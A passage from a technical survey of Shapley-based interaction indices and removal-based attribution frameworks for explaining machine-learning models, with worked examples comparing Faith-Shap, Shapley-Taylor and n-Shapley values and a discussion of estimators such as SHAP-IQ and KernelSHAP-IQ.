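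An axiom described in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) explains the −2. Under this axiom, a three-player score is the change in two players' interaction when the third joins. Without the third voter, the other two need each other for a majority, and their discrete derivative is 1. With the third voter, either of them is enough, and the derivative is −1. The change is −2 and the average is 0. A pair score of 0 is the correct average but doesn't show the change of sign, while Shapley-Taylor's 1/3 suggests that the voters mainly complement one another. At order 3, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give 1 to each pair and −2 to the trio.

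### Faith-Shap: the best fit to the game

Tsai and colleagues consider both the recursive axiom and interaction distribution less natural than Shapley's own axioms. They start instead from the fact that Shapley values are the best additive fit to the value function under certain weights. Faith-Shap keeps those weights and adds terms for groups up to order $n$. Its scores $E_T$ minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\left[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{\substack{\emptyset\ne T\subseteq S\\|T|\le n}}E_T\right]^2,$$

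subject to the condition that all scores sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index of this best-fit kind satisfies linearity, symmetry, null and efficiency.

In the running example, Faith-Shap at order 2 gives the same scores as n-Shapley values. This always happens with three features, because both methods divide a trio's dividend the same way.

| Index at order 2 | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Sum |
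|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 23.5 |
| Chaining | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| n-Shapley values | 1 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Requiring a best fit is also an added condition, and the best fit depends on how the coalitions are weighted. Weighting all coalitions equally, with no requirement to match the full output, gives another index, Faith-Banzhaf. It equals the Banzhaf interaction index for the largest permitted groups. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) traces this kind of approximation to earlier work by Hammer and Holzman.

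In the running example, Faith-Banzhaf has a constant of 0.75, single-feature scores of 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and the same pair scores as Faith-Shap. Its prediction is off by 0.75 for each of the eight coalitions. Faith-Shap is exact for the empty and full sets but off by 1 for the other six. An analyst who wants the scores to add up to the model's output therefore has to accept a worse fit on the other coalitions.

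### A pure four-way interaction

The smallest example that separates all three efficient indices is a model that outputs 1 if four features are all present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend belongs to the group of four. At order 2, the indices divide it as follows:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 |

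With four features and six pairs, each row sums to 1. To compare the fit, one can add up the scores inside a coalition of each size:

| Features present | True output | n-Shapley values | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/10 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By Faith-Shap's own weighted measure, the error of n-Shapley values is only 6% larger than Faith-Shap's, while Shapley-Taylor's error is almost twice as large. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but wrongly predicts half of the output when three features are present.

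No feature lowers this model's output in any coalition, so the negative scores for single features make sense only as parts of such an approximation. A bar chart of these scores would wrongly suggest that some features do lower the output. Shapley-Taylor is better here because its score for a single feature always equals the effect of adding that feature alone.

But Shapley-Taylor only moves the problem to the pairs. Each pair scores 1/6, although no pair has any effect without the other two features. Pair scores under n-Shapley values have the same fault, but each equals the value of the pair treated as a single player. Merging two of the four features leaves three equal players, so each is worth 1/3.

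Negative scores remain in this example when the order is raised to 3. n-Shapley values then give 0 to each feature, −1/6 to each pair and 1/2 to each trio. Faith-Shap gives 1/20, −1/5 and 1/2, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0, 0 and 1/4. All three put the whole output on the group of four only at order 4. Enouen and Liu prove a general limit of this kind for Faith-Shap, which has to mix larger interactions into the scores of smaller groups, so even the best available fit can be poor.

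The difference between Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values grows with the size of the interaction. For a pure interaction of ten features, Faith-Shap's pair scores at order 2 sum to about 2.5 and its single-feature scores to about −1.5, compared with 5 and −4 for n-Shapley values. As the interaction gets larger, the n-Shapley sums grow in magnitude without limit, while the Faith-Shap sums approach 3 and −2. Faith-Shap is therefore safer at low order if a model has very large interactions.

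### Which coalitions count most

At order 2, the indices all score a pair of features by its average discrete derivative over random sets of the other features. To form each set, one draws a probability $p$ and includes each of the other features independently with that probability. The indices differ only in the distribution of $p$. Tsai and colleagues derive this form for Faith-Shap, and the forms for the other indices follow from the definitions above.

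| Index | Distribution of $p$ | Pair's share of a trio's dividend | Of a group of four | Of a group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction, n-Shapley values | Uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| Banzhaf interaction | Always 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.004 |
| Chaining | Density $2p$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.200 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Density $2(1-p)$ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.022 |
| Faith-Shap | Density $6p(1-p)$ | 1/2 | 3/10 | 0.055 |

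Shapley-Taylor therefore pays most attention to inputs with few features present, chaining to inputs with many, and Faith-Shap to those in between.

Tsai and colleagues argue against Shapley-Taylor with an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair lowers the group's total by 0.1 because the two people may not cooperate. They argue that a good explanation should give each person a score near 1 and each pair a score near −0.1.

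| Index at order 2 | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |

Shapley-Taylor suggests that people help one another, although pairing only causes a loss when others are present. A pair's discrete derivative is 1.9 when nobody else is present, because two people can start the task and one cannot. It is −1.1 when one other person is present and −0.1 when more are. Shapley-Taylor gives 18% of the weight to the case with nobody else present, compared with 10% in the Shapley interaction index and less than 5% in Faith-Shap.

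If each pair costs 0.2 instead, the full team earns 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although a team of five earns 3. Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair.

Tsai and colleagues also describe a family of eleven who can build wind turbines at a unit cost that falls with the number built. The family already owns one turbine, so a member who takes part alone has no building cost. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, which reflects the savings from building together, while the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29. (The printed payoff formula has a sign error, but these scores match the cost function in the text.)

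In both examples, the exception to the general pattern concerns people acting alone, where Shapley-Taylor has to be exact. A score of 0 for a lone worker is arguably correct, since that worker produces nothing alone, but whether it is useful depends on the application. For a neural network, a "lone feature" is an input with everything else removed, such as one visible patch in a black image. The network's output there may be erratic, and the Shapley-Taylor scores of single features depend only on that output and the output for the empty input. This is a strong practical reason to prefer Faith-Shap when the baseline is artificial. If the baseline is a meaningful starting point, such as a patient's previous test results, the effect of changing one feature alone may be what the analyst wants to know.

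Faith-Shap's single-feature scores are harder to explain. Fumagalli and colleagues note in *SHAP-IQ* that nobody has found a simple expression for Faith-Shap's lower-order scores in terms of discrete derivatives. An analyst can say that the scores belong to the best-fitting formula, but cannot easily say which average effect each one measures.

### Word pairs in trained networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a convolutional network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. They removed a word by setting its embedding, the vector that represents it in the network, to zero. In a sentence ending in "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. In another review, "crisp" interacted strongly with the opening word "A", which had almost no effect of its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that the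 network gives extra weight to "crisp" near the start of a review.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* also examines QANet, a network that answers questions about a passage. Earlier work had shown which words of a question mattered, but not which words of the passage they matched. Shapley-Taylor values showed such matches, for example between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the passage.

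In a random forest that predicted house prices, most of the influential feature pairs were substitutes, with interaction scores opposite in sign to the features' individual effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues think this is because the features are correlated. They used baseline removal, replacing each removed feature with its average, so correlation in the data could produce these interactions only by affecting what the forest learned.

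Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain BERT, a transformer language model, on the first two sentences of film reviews. In "Never forgot this movie", both "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores, but the pair scored +0.818. In a review that the model classified as negative, the pair "appalling waste" scored +0.357. The positive score makes sense if the two words express overlapping criticism, because it corrects for counting the overlap twice.

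These results show that the networks respond to recognisable combinations of words. But they do not show which index is best, because both teams selected interesting examples and neither had an independent measure of how strongly the words should interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues could also have missed some interactions in the two language tasks, because they searched only within a small set of influential words. They chose this set with Integrated Gradients, which scores each word individually, so they might have excluded words whose effects cancel in their individual scores.

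## Frameworks that unify removal-based attributions

An interaction index only determines how to combine the values of $v$. Two explanations can use the same index and still disagree, because they remove features differently or because one explains a prediction and the other explains the model's accuracy. In 2021, Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee separated these choices in a framework called "explaining by removing", which describes a method by what behaviour it explains, how it removes features and how it summarises the results. Gevaert and Saeys keep these three choices but require the summary to be a weighted sum, so they can prove theorems about all such methods at once.

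### Three choices in one formula

Let $P_T(f)$ be the model after the removal of the features in $T$. A removal operator has to meet two conditions: $P_T(f)$ must not depend on any feature in $T$, and removing nothing must leave $f$ unchanged. Let $B$ be the step that turns a model into the behaviour of interest, such as its output, its loss on one example, its average loss over a dataset or the variance of its output. A removal-based attribution method gives a group $S$ the score

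$$m(f,S)(x)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\alpha_T^S\,B\left(P_T(f)\right)(x).$$

The numbers $\alpha_T^S$ are the aggregation coefficients, which stay the same for every model and input. Many familiar methods fit this formula:

| Method | Behaviour | Removal | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output | Baseline | Remove one patch from the full input |
| SHAP | Output | Marginal or conditional | Equal weights for all orderings |
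| ASV | Output | Conditional | Chosen weights for the orderings |
| Permutation importance | Average loss | Marginal | Remove one feature from the full input |
| Leave one covariate out | Average loss | Retraining | Remove one feature from the full input |
| Interaction indices | Any | Any | Weights for groups as well as single features |

Changing only the coefficients can greatly change an explanation. In the running example, four different explanations use the same eight values of $v$. Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives scores of 12, 10 and 6, while adding one at a time to the empty input gives 2, 0 and 0. The Shapley values are 6, 4 and 2, and the ASVs for the order 1, 2, 3 are 2, 4 and 6.

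Some weighted sums give credit to features that don't affect the output. Occlusion, for example, slides a grey square across an image and gives each pixel the average drop in output over all the squares that cover it. Suppose the running example's features lie in a row, and we add a feature 4, which the model ignores, after feature 3. If we replace the square with a window that covers two neighbouring features, the only window over feature 4 also covers feature 3. Removing both reduces the output from 12 to 6, so feature 4 scores 6.

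Gevaert and Saeys call a method internally consistent if it gives a score of zero to any feature whose removal never changes the behaviour, and to every group containing that feature. They prove that this holds exactly when each group's score is a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives. All the interaction indices compared so far have this form, but occlusion has it only when its window is a single feature.

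They also show that every removal-based method computes a value or interaction index for some cooperative game, possibly after adding a constant to the game. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a weighted sum of the model's behaviour under different removals is a weighted sum of the values of $v$. They find it surprising because the inventors of occlusion and several other methods did not use game theory. The condition on discrete derivatives is more informative, since some methods do not satisfy it.

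### Every decomposition comes from a removal operator

Any set of removal operators also splits the model into terms. With $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, the canonical additive decomposition is

$$g_S(f)=P_{\bar S}(f)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}g_T(f)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}P_{\bar T}(f).$$

The term for $S$ is the model's behaviour with every feature outside $S$ removed, minus the terms for all smaller groups inside $S$. If the behaviour being explained is the model's output, the terms at a given input are the dividends.

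Here, an additive decomposition is a rule that assigns a functional decomposition to every function in some space. Gevaert and Saeys prove that a rule is an additive decomposition if and only if this formula produces it from some set of removal operators.

The proof closely resembles that of Bordt and von Luxburg's correspondence between value functions and decompositions, but its use beyond Shapley values is new. For example, occlusion and baseline Shapley values share one decomposition and differ only in how they add up its terms. In the running example, removing feature 1 from the full input deletes all three terms, so one-feature occlusion gives the feature $2+4+6=12$. Its Shapley value is 6 because it receives only a share of the joint terms.

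### Guarantees about the model

Because axioms for the game $v$ do not always carry over to the model, Gevaert and Saeys add three more functional axioms to their functional null axiom. Each gives a guarantee about the model itself and follows from the matching axiom for games together with a condition on the removal operator:

| Functional axiom | Guarantee | Condition on removal |
|---|---|---|
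| Null | A feature the model ignores scores 0, and so does every group containing it | Also removing an ignored feature changes nothing |
| Dummy | A feature whose effect the model only adds to the rest has no interactions, and its score depends on its own value alone | The decomposition never combines such a feature with others |
| Symmetry | Two features the model treats alike score the same when their values are equal | Removing one has the same effect as removing the other at such inputs |
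| Anonymity | Relabelling the features only relabels the scores | Removal treats all features alike |

For linear removal operators, the condition for the null axiom is equivalent to minimality, which also implies the condition for the dummy axiom. Baseline and marginal removal therefore meet both conditions, while conditional removal meets neither.

In game theory, a rule that satisfies the dummy axiom also satisfies the null axiom, but this does not hold for the functional versions of these axioms. For example, a method that gives every feature a score of 1, whatever the model, satisfies the functional dummy axiom but not the functional null axiom.

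The dummy guarantee also requires the method to explain the output itself. Take the model $x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of 0 and a correct label of 2. If the behaviour is the negative squared error, the empty coalition has a value of −4, each single feature has −1, and the pair has 0. The dividend of the pair is $0+1+1-4=-2$, even though the model only adds its inputs. The null guarantee, by contrast, holds for any behaviour.

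Asymmetric Shapley values (ASVs) with marginal removal satisfy the functional null and dummy axioms but, by design, not symmetry or anonymity. For example, for the model $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, adding feature 1 before feature 2 gives them scores of 0 and 1. With conditional removal, which Frye and colleagues use, ASVs also violate the functional null axiom.

For marginal removal to satisfy anonymity, Gevaert and Saeys require all features to have the same marginal distribution, but that is enough only if each removed feature is drawn separately. If the removed features are drawn together, the joint distribution must also stay the same when features are relabelled. For example, if three standard normal features are independent except for a correlation of 0.8 between the first two, joint draws at the input (1, 1, 1) give the two features in the model $x_1x_2$ Shapley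 values of 0.1 each. The two features in the model $x_2x_3$ get 0.5 each, even though the models differ only in their feature labels.

The functional axioms serve to describe methods, and a method doesn't have to satisfy them. For example, someone looking for indirect influence may want a method that violates the functional null axiom.

### Pure, partial and full effects

Gevaert and Saeys leave the aggregation coefficients free, whereas Fumagalli and colleagues' 2025 framework restricts them to three settings. The framework arranges explanations along two axes. The first is the removal operator, which can be baseline, marginal or conditional, listed from least to most influenced by the data's distribution. The second is how much larger groups of features influence the explanation. A pure effect measures what happens when all other features are absent, a full effect measures what happens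 when they are all present, and a partial effect averages over coalitions, as the Shapley value does.

An effect can be individual, joint or an interaction. An individual effect belongs to one feature. A joint effect is the total change from adding a group of features at once. An interaction effect is the group's discrete derivative, which excludes what its members and smaller subgroups contribute by themselves.

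| In the running example | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effect of feature 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Individual effect of feature 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Individual effect of feature 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Joint effect of {1, 2} | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Interaction effect of {1, 2} | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The partial joint effect of 9 is the Shapley value that features 1 and 2 would have if they were a single player. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a Python package that computes 18 indices and related concepts, and also separate joint values from interaction indices. In a model of survival on the Titanic, Fumagalli and colleagues found that the joint effects of pairs were very similar, because sex dominated every pair that included it. The interaction effects were more informative and showed synergies between sex and ticket class and between sex and port of embarkation.

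Moving from pure to full effects gives more weight to the dividends of larger groups, but doesn't necessarily increase a feature's score. If one feature is an exact copy of another, conditional removal can give it a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of ½ and a full effect of 0, because the pair's dividend is −1.

The scale also fits n-Shapley values imperfectly. Fumagalli and colleagues class them as partial interaction effects, but at order 2, feature 2 in the running example scores −1, below both its pure effect of 0 and its full effect of 10. The score includes the trio's dividend with a weight of −1/6, while a scale from "none" to "all" suggests weights between 0 and 1.

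### Explaining outputs, variance and accuracy

The same effects apply to three games. The local game uses the prediction for one input. The sensitivity game uses the variance of the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the risk game uses the negative expected loss. With $F_S$ for the model after the removal of all features outside $S$, their value functions are

$$F_S(x),\qquad \mathrm{Var}\left[F_S(X)\right],\qquad -\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(F_S(X),Y)\right],$$

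where $\ell$ is the loss and $Y$ the correct label. Together with the two axes, the games cover a long list of methods. A centred partial dependence plot shows pure marginal effects in the local game, and permutation importance measures full marginal effects in the risk game. Sobol' indices, a standard tool for tracing a model's variance to its inputs, measure pure or full effects in the sensitivity game.

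If the features are independent, the dividends of the sensitivity game are the variances of the model's terms. In the running example with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the terms $2x_1$, $4x_1x_2$ and $6x_1x_2x_3$ have variances of 4, 16 and 36. Splitting each variance equally among the features in its term gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ partial effects of 24, 20 and 12, which sum to the output's variance of 56.

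Fumagalli and colleagues show that when features are dependent, covariances between the terms also enter the dividends. A model without interactions can therefore get a nonzero interaction score. For $x_1+x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and correlation $s$, marginal removal gives each feature a dividend of 1 and the pair a dividend of $2s$. The pair's score has the same sign as $s$, although the model is the same in either case.

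### Results on synthetic and real data

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the grid with four normally distributed features whose correlations are all 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted models of the correct form to known formulas and explained the input (1, 1, 1, 1). The simplest formula is $2x_1+2x_2+2x_3$, which ignores $x_4$. Baseline removal at 0 and marginal removal give 2 to each used feature and 0 to $x_4$, for every correlation and every kind of effect. Conditional removal gives very different scores. For a correlation of 0.9, the definitions imply these exact values:

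| Conditional removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 5.6 | 1.53 | 0.07 |
| $x_4$ | 5.4 | 1.41 | 0 |

Knowing any one feature reveals most of the output, so all the pure effects are large. Once three features are known, the fourth adds almost nothing, so all the full effects are small. A reader would think $x_4$ mattered nearly as much as the others from the pure effects alone, and that nothing mattered from the full effects alone.

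Adding the interactions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ to the formula makes marginal removal depend on the correlation too. The pure effect of $x_3$ rises from 2 to 2.9 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because the average of $x_1x_2$, which multiplies $x_3$, grows with the correlation. These experiments confirm that the estimates match the definitions but cannot show which explanation is most useful.

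The results for California house prices are harder to interpret. In the sensitivity game for a gradient-boosted tree model, latitude and longitude had strong pure effects and a negative interaction, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpreted as redundancy. In the risk game for a neural network, the two coordinates had negative pure effects and a strong positive interaction. The network predicted worse with only one coordinate than with neither, but having both helped a lot.

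The opposite signs do not contradict each other, because both the model and the game changed. However, the negative score is doubtful evidence of redundancy. Both experiments used marginal removal, and latitude and longitude are negatively correlated in California because the state runs from north-west to south-east. As with $x_1+x_2$ above, covariance between the two features' terms could make the score negative even if the model only added those terms.

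A clearer example comes from a version of DistilBERT trained to score film reviews from −1 to 1, which gave 0.81 to the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, yet its partial and full effects were positive. At order 2, n-Shapley values showed strong positive interactions of "but" with "bad" and with "enjoyable", which fits the word's role in reversing the criticism. However, the model already gave 0.54 to a sentence of mask tokens, so the explanation divided only the remaining 0.28, and all the attribution scores depend on this baseline.

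### Symmetric indices as one class

The frameworks also show how far one can generalise the interaction indices themselves. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues work with the class of cardinal interaction indices,

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}w_{|S|}(|T|)\,\Delta_S v(T),$$

which is the form that Grabisch and Roubens derived from linearity, symmetry and the null axiom. The class includes the Shapley, Banzhaf and chaining indices, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values.

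In this form, n-Shapley values can have negative weights. With three features and order 2, a single feature's score is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions. The weight is 5/6 when no other feature is present, 1/6 for each case with one other feature, and −1/6 when both others are present. For feature 2 in the running example, the contributions are 0, 4, 0 and 10, in that order, so the score is $\tfrac46-\tfrac{10}6=-1$.

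These weights sum to 1, which is enough for *SHAP-IQ* to call an index "cardinal-probabilistic". Gevaert and Saeys also require the weights to be nonnegative, so that they form a probability distribution. Under their definition, a score can be negative only if at least one of the discrete derivatives is negative.

### Shapley-Taylor with a causal order

ASVs fall outside the cardinal class because their weights depend on which features are present, not just on how many. Interaction scores can still be combined with unequally weighted orderings. The Shapley-Taylor index averages over random orderings, and Gevaert and Saeys point out that its scores sum correctly for each ordering separately. So they also sum correctly under any distribution over orderings.

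In the Shapley-Taylor index of order $n$, a group of at most $n$ features keeps its own dividend. A larger group's dividend goes to the last $n$ of its features in the ordering. Each dividend therefore counts exactly once. ASVs follow the same rule with $n=1$.

At order 2, the running example has only one dividend to assign in this way, the trio's 6:

| Orderings | {1} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Sum |
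|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley-Taylor) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| The three with 1 before 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Features 2 and 3 score 0 on their own in every row. The causal order affects only how credit is split for groups of more than $n$ features, which have no score of their own. It therefore matters less as $n$ rises, and has no effect once $n$ equals the number of features. In Frye and colleagues' example of a cause and its exact copy, setting $n = 2$ gives 1 to each feature and −1 to the pair, whichever feature is placed first in the causal order. These scores show that the two features carry the same information, but the cause no longer gets more credit than its copy.

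Gevaert and Saeys leave open whether every index with certain properties comes from a distribution over orderings. The scores must satisfy efficiency and Shapley-Taylor's interaction distribution axiom, and each must be an average of discrete derivatives with non-negative weights. The answer is no, as an example with four features at order 2 shows. Let each single feature score its own dividend, and let each pair score its discrete derivative with a fixed set of other features present:

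| Pair | Other features present |
|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} | None |
| {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 2 |
| {3, 4} | 1 and 2 |

The dividend of {1, 2, 3} then goes to the pair {2, 3}, and the dividend of {1, 2, 4} goes to {1, 4}. The pair {3, 4} receives the dividends of the other two trios and of the group of four. Every dividend counts once, so the scores sum to the full output. But no distribution over orderings can produce these scores, because the score of {2, 3} requires feature 1 to come before feature 2 in every ordering, and the score of {1, 4} requires feature 2 to come before feature 1.

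Weber's theorem rules out such conflicts for single features, but an analyst who wants group scores with a consistent causal order has to explicitly require a distribution over orderings.

### What a common framework settles

A shared formula makes it easier to find why two attribution methods disagree, because researchers can change one choice at a time. Frye and colleagues' test on brain signals changed both the removal operator and the aggregation coefficients, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

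The formula does not determine which choice is best. Fumagalli and colleagues offer practitioners four questions, about the game, the type of effect, the removal operator and the influence of larger groups, but the answers depend on the purpose of the explanation. Measures of explanation quality do not identify the best choice either. Gevaert and Saeys cite studies in which these measures disagreed about the best method, and add that it is still unclear exactly what they measure.

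Some methods fall outside these frameworks. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs for masked versions of the input. For tabular data, it can meet Gevaert and Saeys' definition because the fitted coefficients are weighted sums of those outputs. For images, LIME first divides the picture into segments whose number and position vary, so no fixed set of features or coefficients applies to all inputs, and Gevaert and Saeys' theorems do not cover it. Neither framework covers counterfactual explanations, which look for a changed input that would produce a different output.

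Integrated Gradients is a borderline case. It averages the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Fumagalli and colleagues class it as a partial effect because it shares each interaction among the features involved. However, the shares depend on more than $v$. The models $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have the same coalition values at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, so any removal-based method that uses this baseline and explains the output gives them the same scores. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of ⅓ and ⅔ for the first model, and ⅔ and ⅓ for the second.

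## Computing and estimating the attributions

Every removal-based score is a weighted sum of values of $v$, and computing one exactly generally requires all $2^d$ values. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, 20 have about a million, and 30 about a billion. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluated every coalition to compute their n-Shapley values, so they used datasets with few features.

An exact calculation uses the same $2^d$ coalition values at every order. But when an analyst can evaluate only a sample of coalitions, a higher order means estimating more scores from that sample. With 30 features, there are 30 scores at order 1, 465 at order 2 and 4,525 at order 3.

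The computation needed for each value of $v$ depends on how features are removed. Baseline removal takes one run of the network per coalition. Marginal removal averages over background examples, so 1,024 coalitions with 1,000 background examples for each take about a million runs. Conditional removal also requires a model of how the missing features depend on the known ones.

### Fewer orderings for asymmetric Shapley values

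A causal graph rules out many orderings, which can make ASVs easier to compute than ordinary Shapley values. Companeetz and colleagues prove this for Naive Bayes distributions, in which one root feature influences all the others and there are no other links. With conditional removal, computing ordinary Shapley values for such data is #P-hard even if the model uses only one feature, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly does not exist. Distal ASVs can be computed in polynomial time for exactly those families of models whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent.

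The proof uses the fact that the root comes first in every permitted ordering. Once the root's value is known, the other features are independent, so their ASVs are ordinary Shapley values for independent features. The root's score is $v(\{\text{root}\})-v(\emptyset)$, which requires only average outputs. For the converse, one can treat each feature in turn as a root with no influence on the others, which makes the features independent. Averaging the ASVs over all choices of root then gives the ordinary Shapley values.

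The theorem makes ASVs tractable for decision trees, whose average output over independent features is easy to compute, but not for neural networks, where even that average is intractable in general.

For other causal graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group the orderings by the set of features that precede the one being scored. The feature's marginal contribution is the same throughout a group, so they can compute it once per group and weight it by the group's size. They tested this on a version of Child, a standard Bayesian network, that they simplified by removing some arrows. The simplified network has $7.41\times10^{11}$ permitted orderings but an average of only about 2,003 groups per feature, and finding all the groups took less than a second.

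The saving depends on the shape of the graph, and even a shallow tree can have many groups. If a root has 29 direct effects and the graph has no other arrows, each effect has $2^{28}$ groups, or about 268 million. Companeetz and colleagues suggest that shallow trees have few groups, but their upper bound for a tree of depth $h$ with $l$ leaves is $h^l+1$, which grows exponentially with the number of leaves.

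When there are too many groups, we can average over a random sample of permitted orderings, but each permitted ordering must be equally likely. Suppose that feature 1 causes feature 2 in the running example, and that we build each ordering by choosing among the available features with equal probability. The order 3, 1, 2 then comes up half the time instead of a third of the time, and the scores approach 2, 8.5 and 1.5 instead of 2, 8 and 2. Companeetz and colleagues avoid this by choosing each feature with probability proportional to the number of permitted orderings that continue from it.

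On Child, drawing 1,000 orderings took 1.1 seconds and gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors for scores close to zero. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many orderings. The tested models were all decision trees, for which $v$ is quick to compute exactly. For a deep network, estimating the conditional averages is likely to take far longer than drawing the orderings.

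### SHAP-IQ: one model call for every score

Early methods for estimating interactions also sampled orderings. This is wasteful for the Shapley interaction index, because an ordering provides information only about groups whose members happen to be next to each other. SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, samples coalitions instead and works for any cardinal interaction index with known weights $w$. It uses the formula

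$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\left[v(T)-v(\emptyset)\right](-1)^{|S\setminus T|}\,w_{|S|}(|T\setminus S|).$$

Every score is a weighted sum of the same values of $v$, so one evaluation of $v$ can update all of them. In the running example, $v(\{1,3\})=2$ has weight ½ in the Shapley interaction index of {1, 3} and weight −½ in those of {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

The method has four steps:

1. Evaluate all the smallest and largest coalitions, as far as the budget allows, and add up their exact contributions to each score.
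2. Draw other coalitions at random, each with a known probability.
3. Evaluate $v$ for each one, multiply the result by its weight in each score, and divide by the coalition's probability.
4. Average these amounts for each score and add the exact part from the first step.

Dividing by the probability makes the estimates unbiased for any sample size. With $K$ random coalitions, the probability that a score is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(K\epsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single draw.

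That variance can be large. Suppose we skip the first step in the running example and draw from all eight coalitions with equal probability. The index of {1, 2} is 7, but a single draw estimates it as −8, 0, 24 or 48. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 330 draws, although there are only eight coalitions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the variance grows with the square of the size of $v$ and finds that the problem gets worse at higher orders.

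Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a DistilBERT language model and a ResNet18 image classifier, with 14 words or image segments as features, and found it more accurate than sampling orderings. The largest budget was 16,384 model calls, which is enough to evaluate every coalition of 14 features, so the results for smaller budgets are more relevant.

For Faith-Shap, a regression method did better than SHAP-IQ on the language model, but SHAP-IQ did better on an artificial game with 30 players. In one comparison of n-Shapley values up to order 4, the exact part from the first step was more accurate alone than with the random samples added.

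### KernelSHAP-IQ: fitting the scores by regression

Kernel SHAP uses the fact that Shapley values are the best additive fit to $v$. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and finds the single-feature scores that fit them best. KernelSHAP-IQ, also by Fumagalli and colleagues, then fits interactions to the remaining errors. If $\hat v_1(T)$ is the sum of the Shapley values in $T$, the approximation with pairs is

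$$\hat v_2(T)=\hat v_1(T)-\frac12\sum_{|\{i,j\}\cap T|=1}I(\{i,j\}).$$

A pair's index enters this formula only for coalitions that split the pair, that is, contain exactly one of its members. In the running example, {1} and {2, 3} both split the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The Shapley values overestimate the values of these two coalitions by 4 and 6. The best single correction for both is 5, so the indices of the two pairs must sum to 10. By the same reasoning, the indices of {1, 2} and {2, 3} sum to 10, and those of {1, 3} and {2, 3} sum to 6. The only solution is 7 for {1, 2} and 3 for each of the other pairs, which are the exact Shapley interaction indices.

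A regression fitted to a sample of coalitions requires at least as many distinct evaluations as it has unknown scores. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 trios, so the number of evaluations required rises quickly as the interaction order increases. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but impractical for large numbers of higher-order terms.

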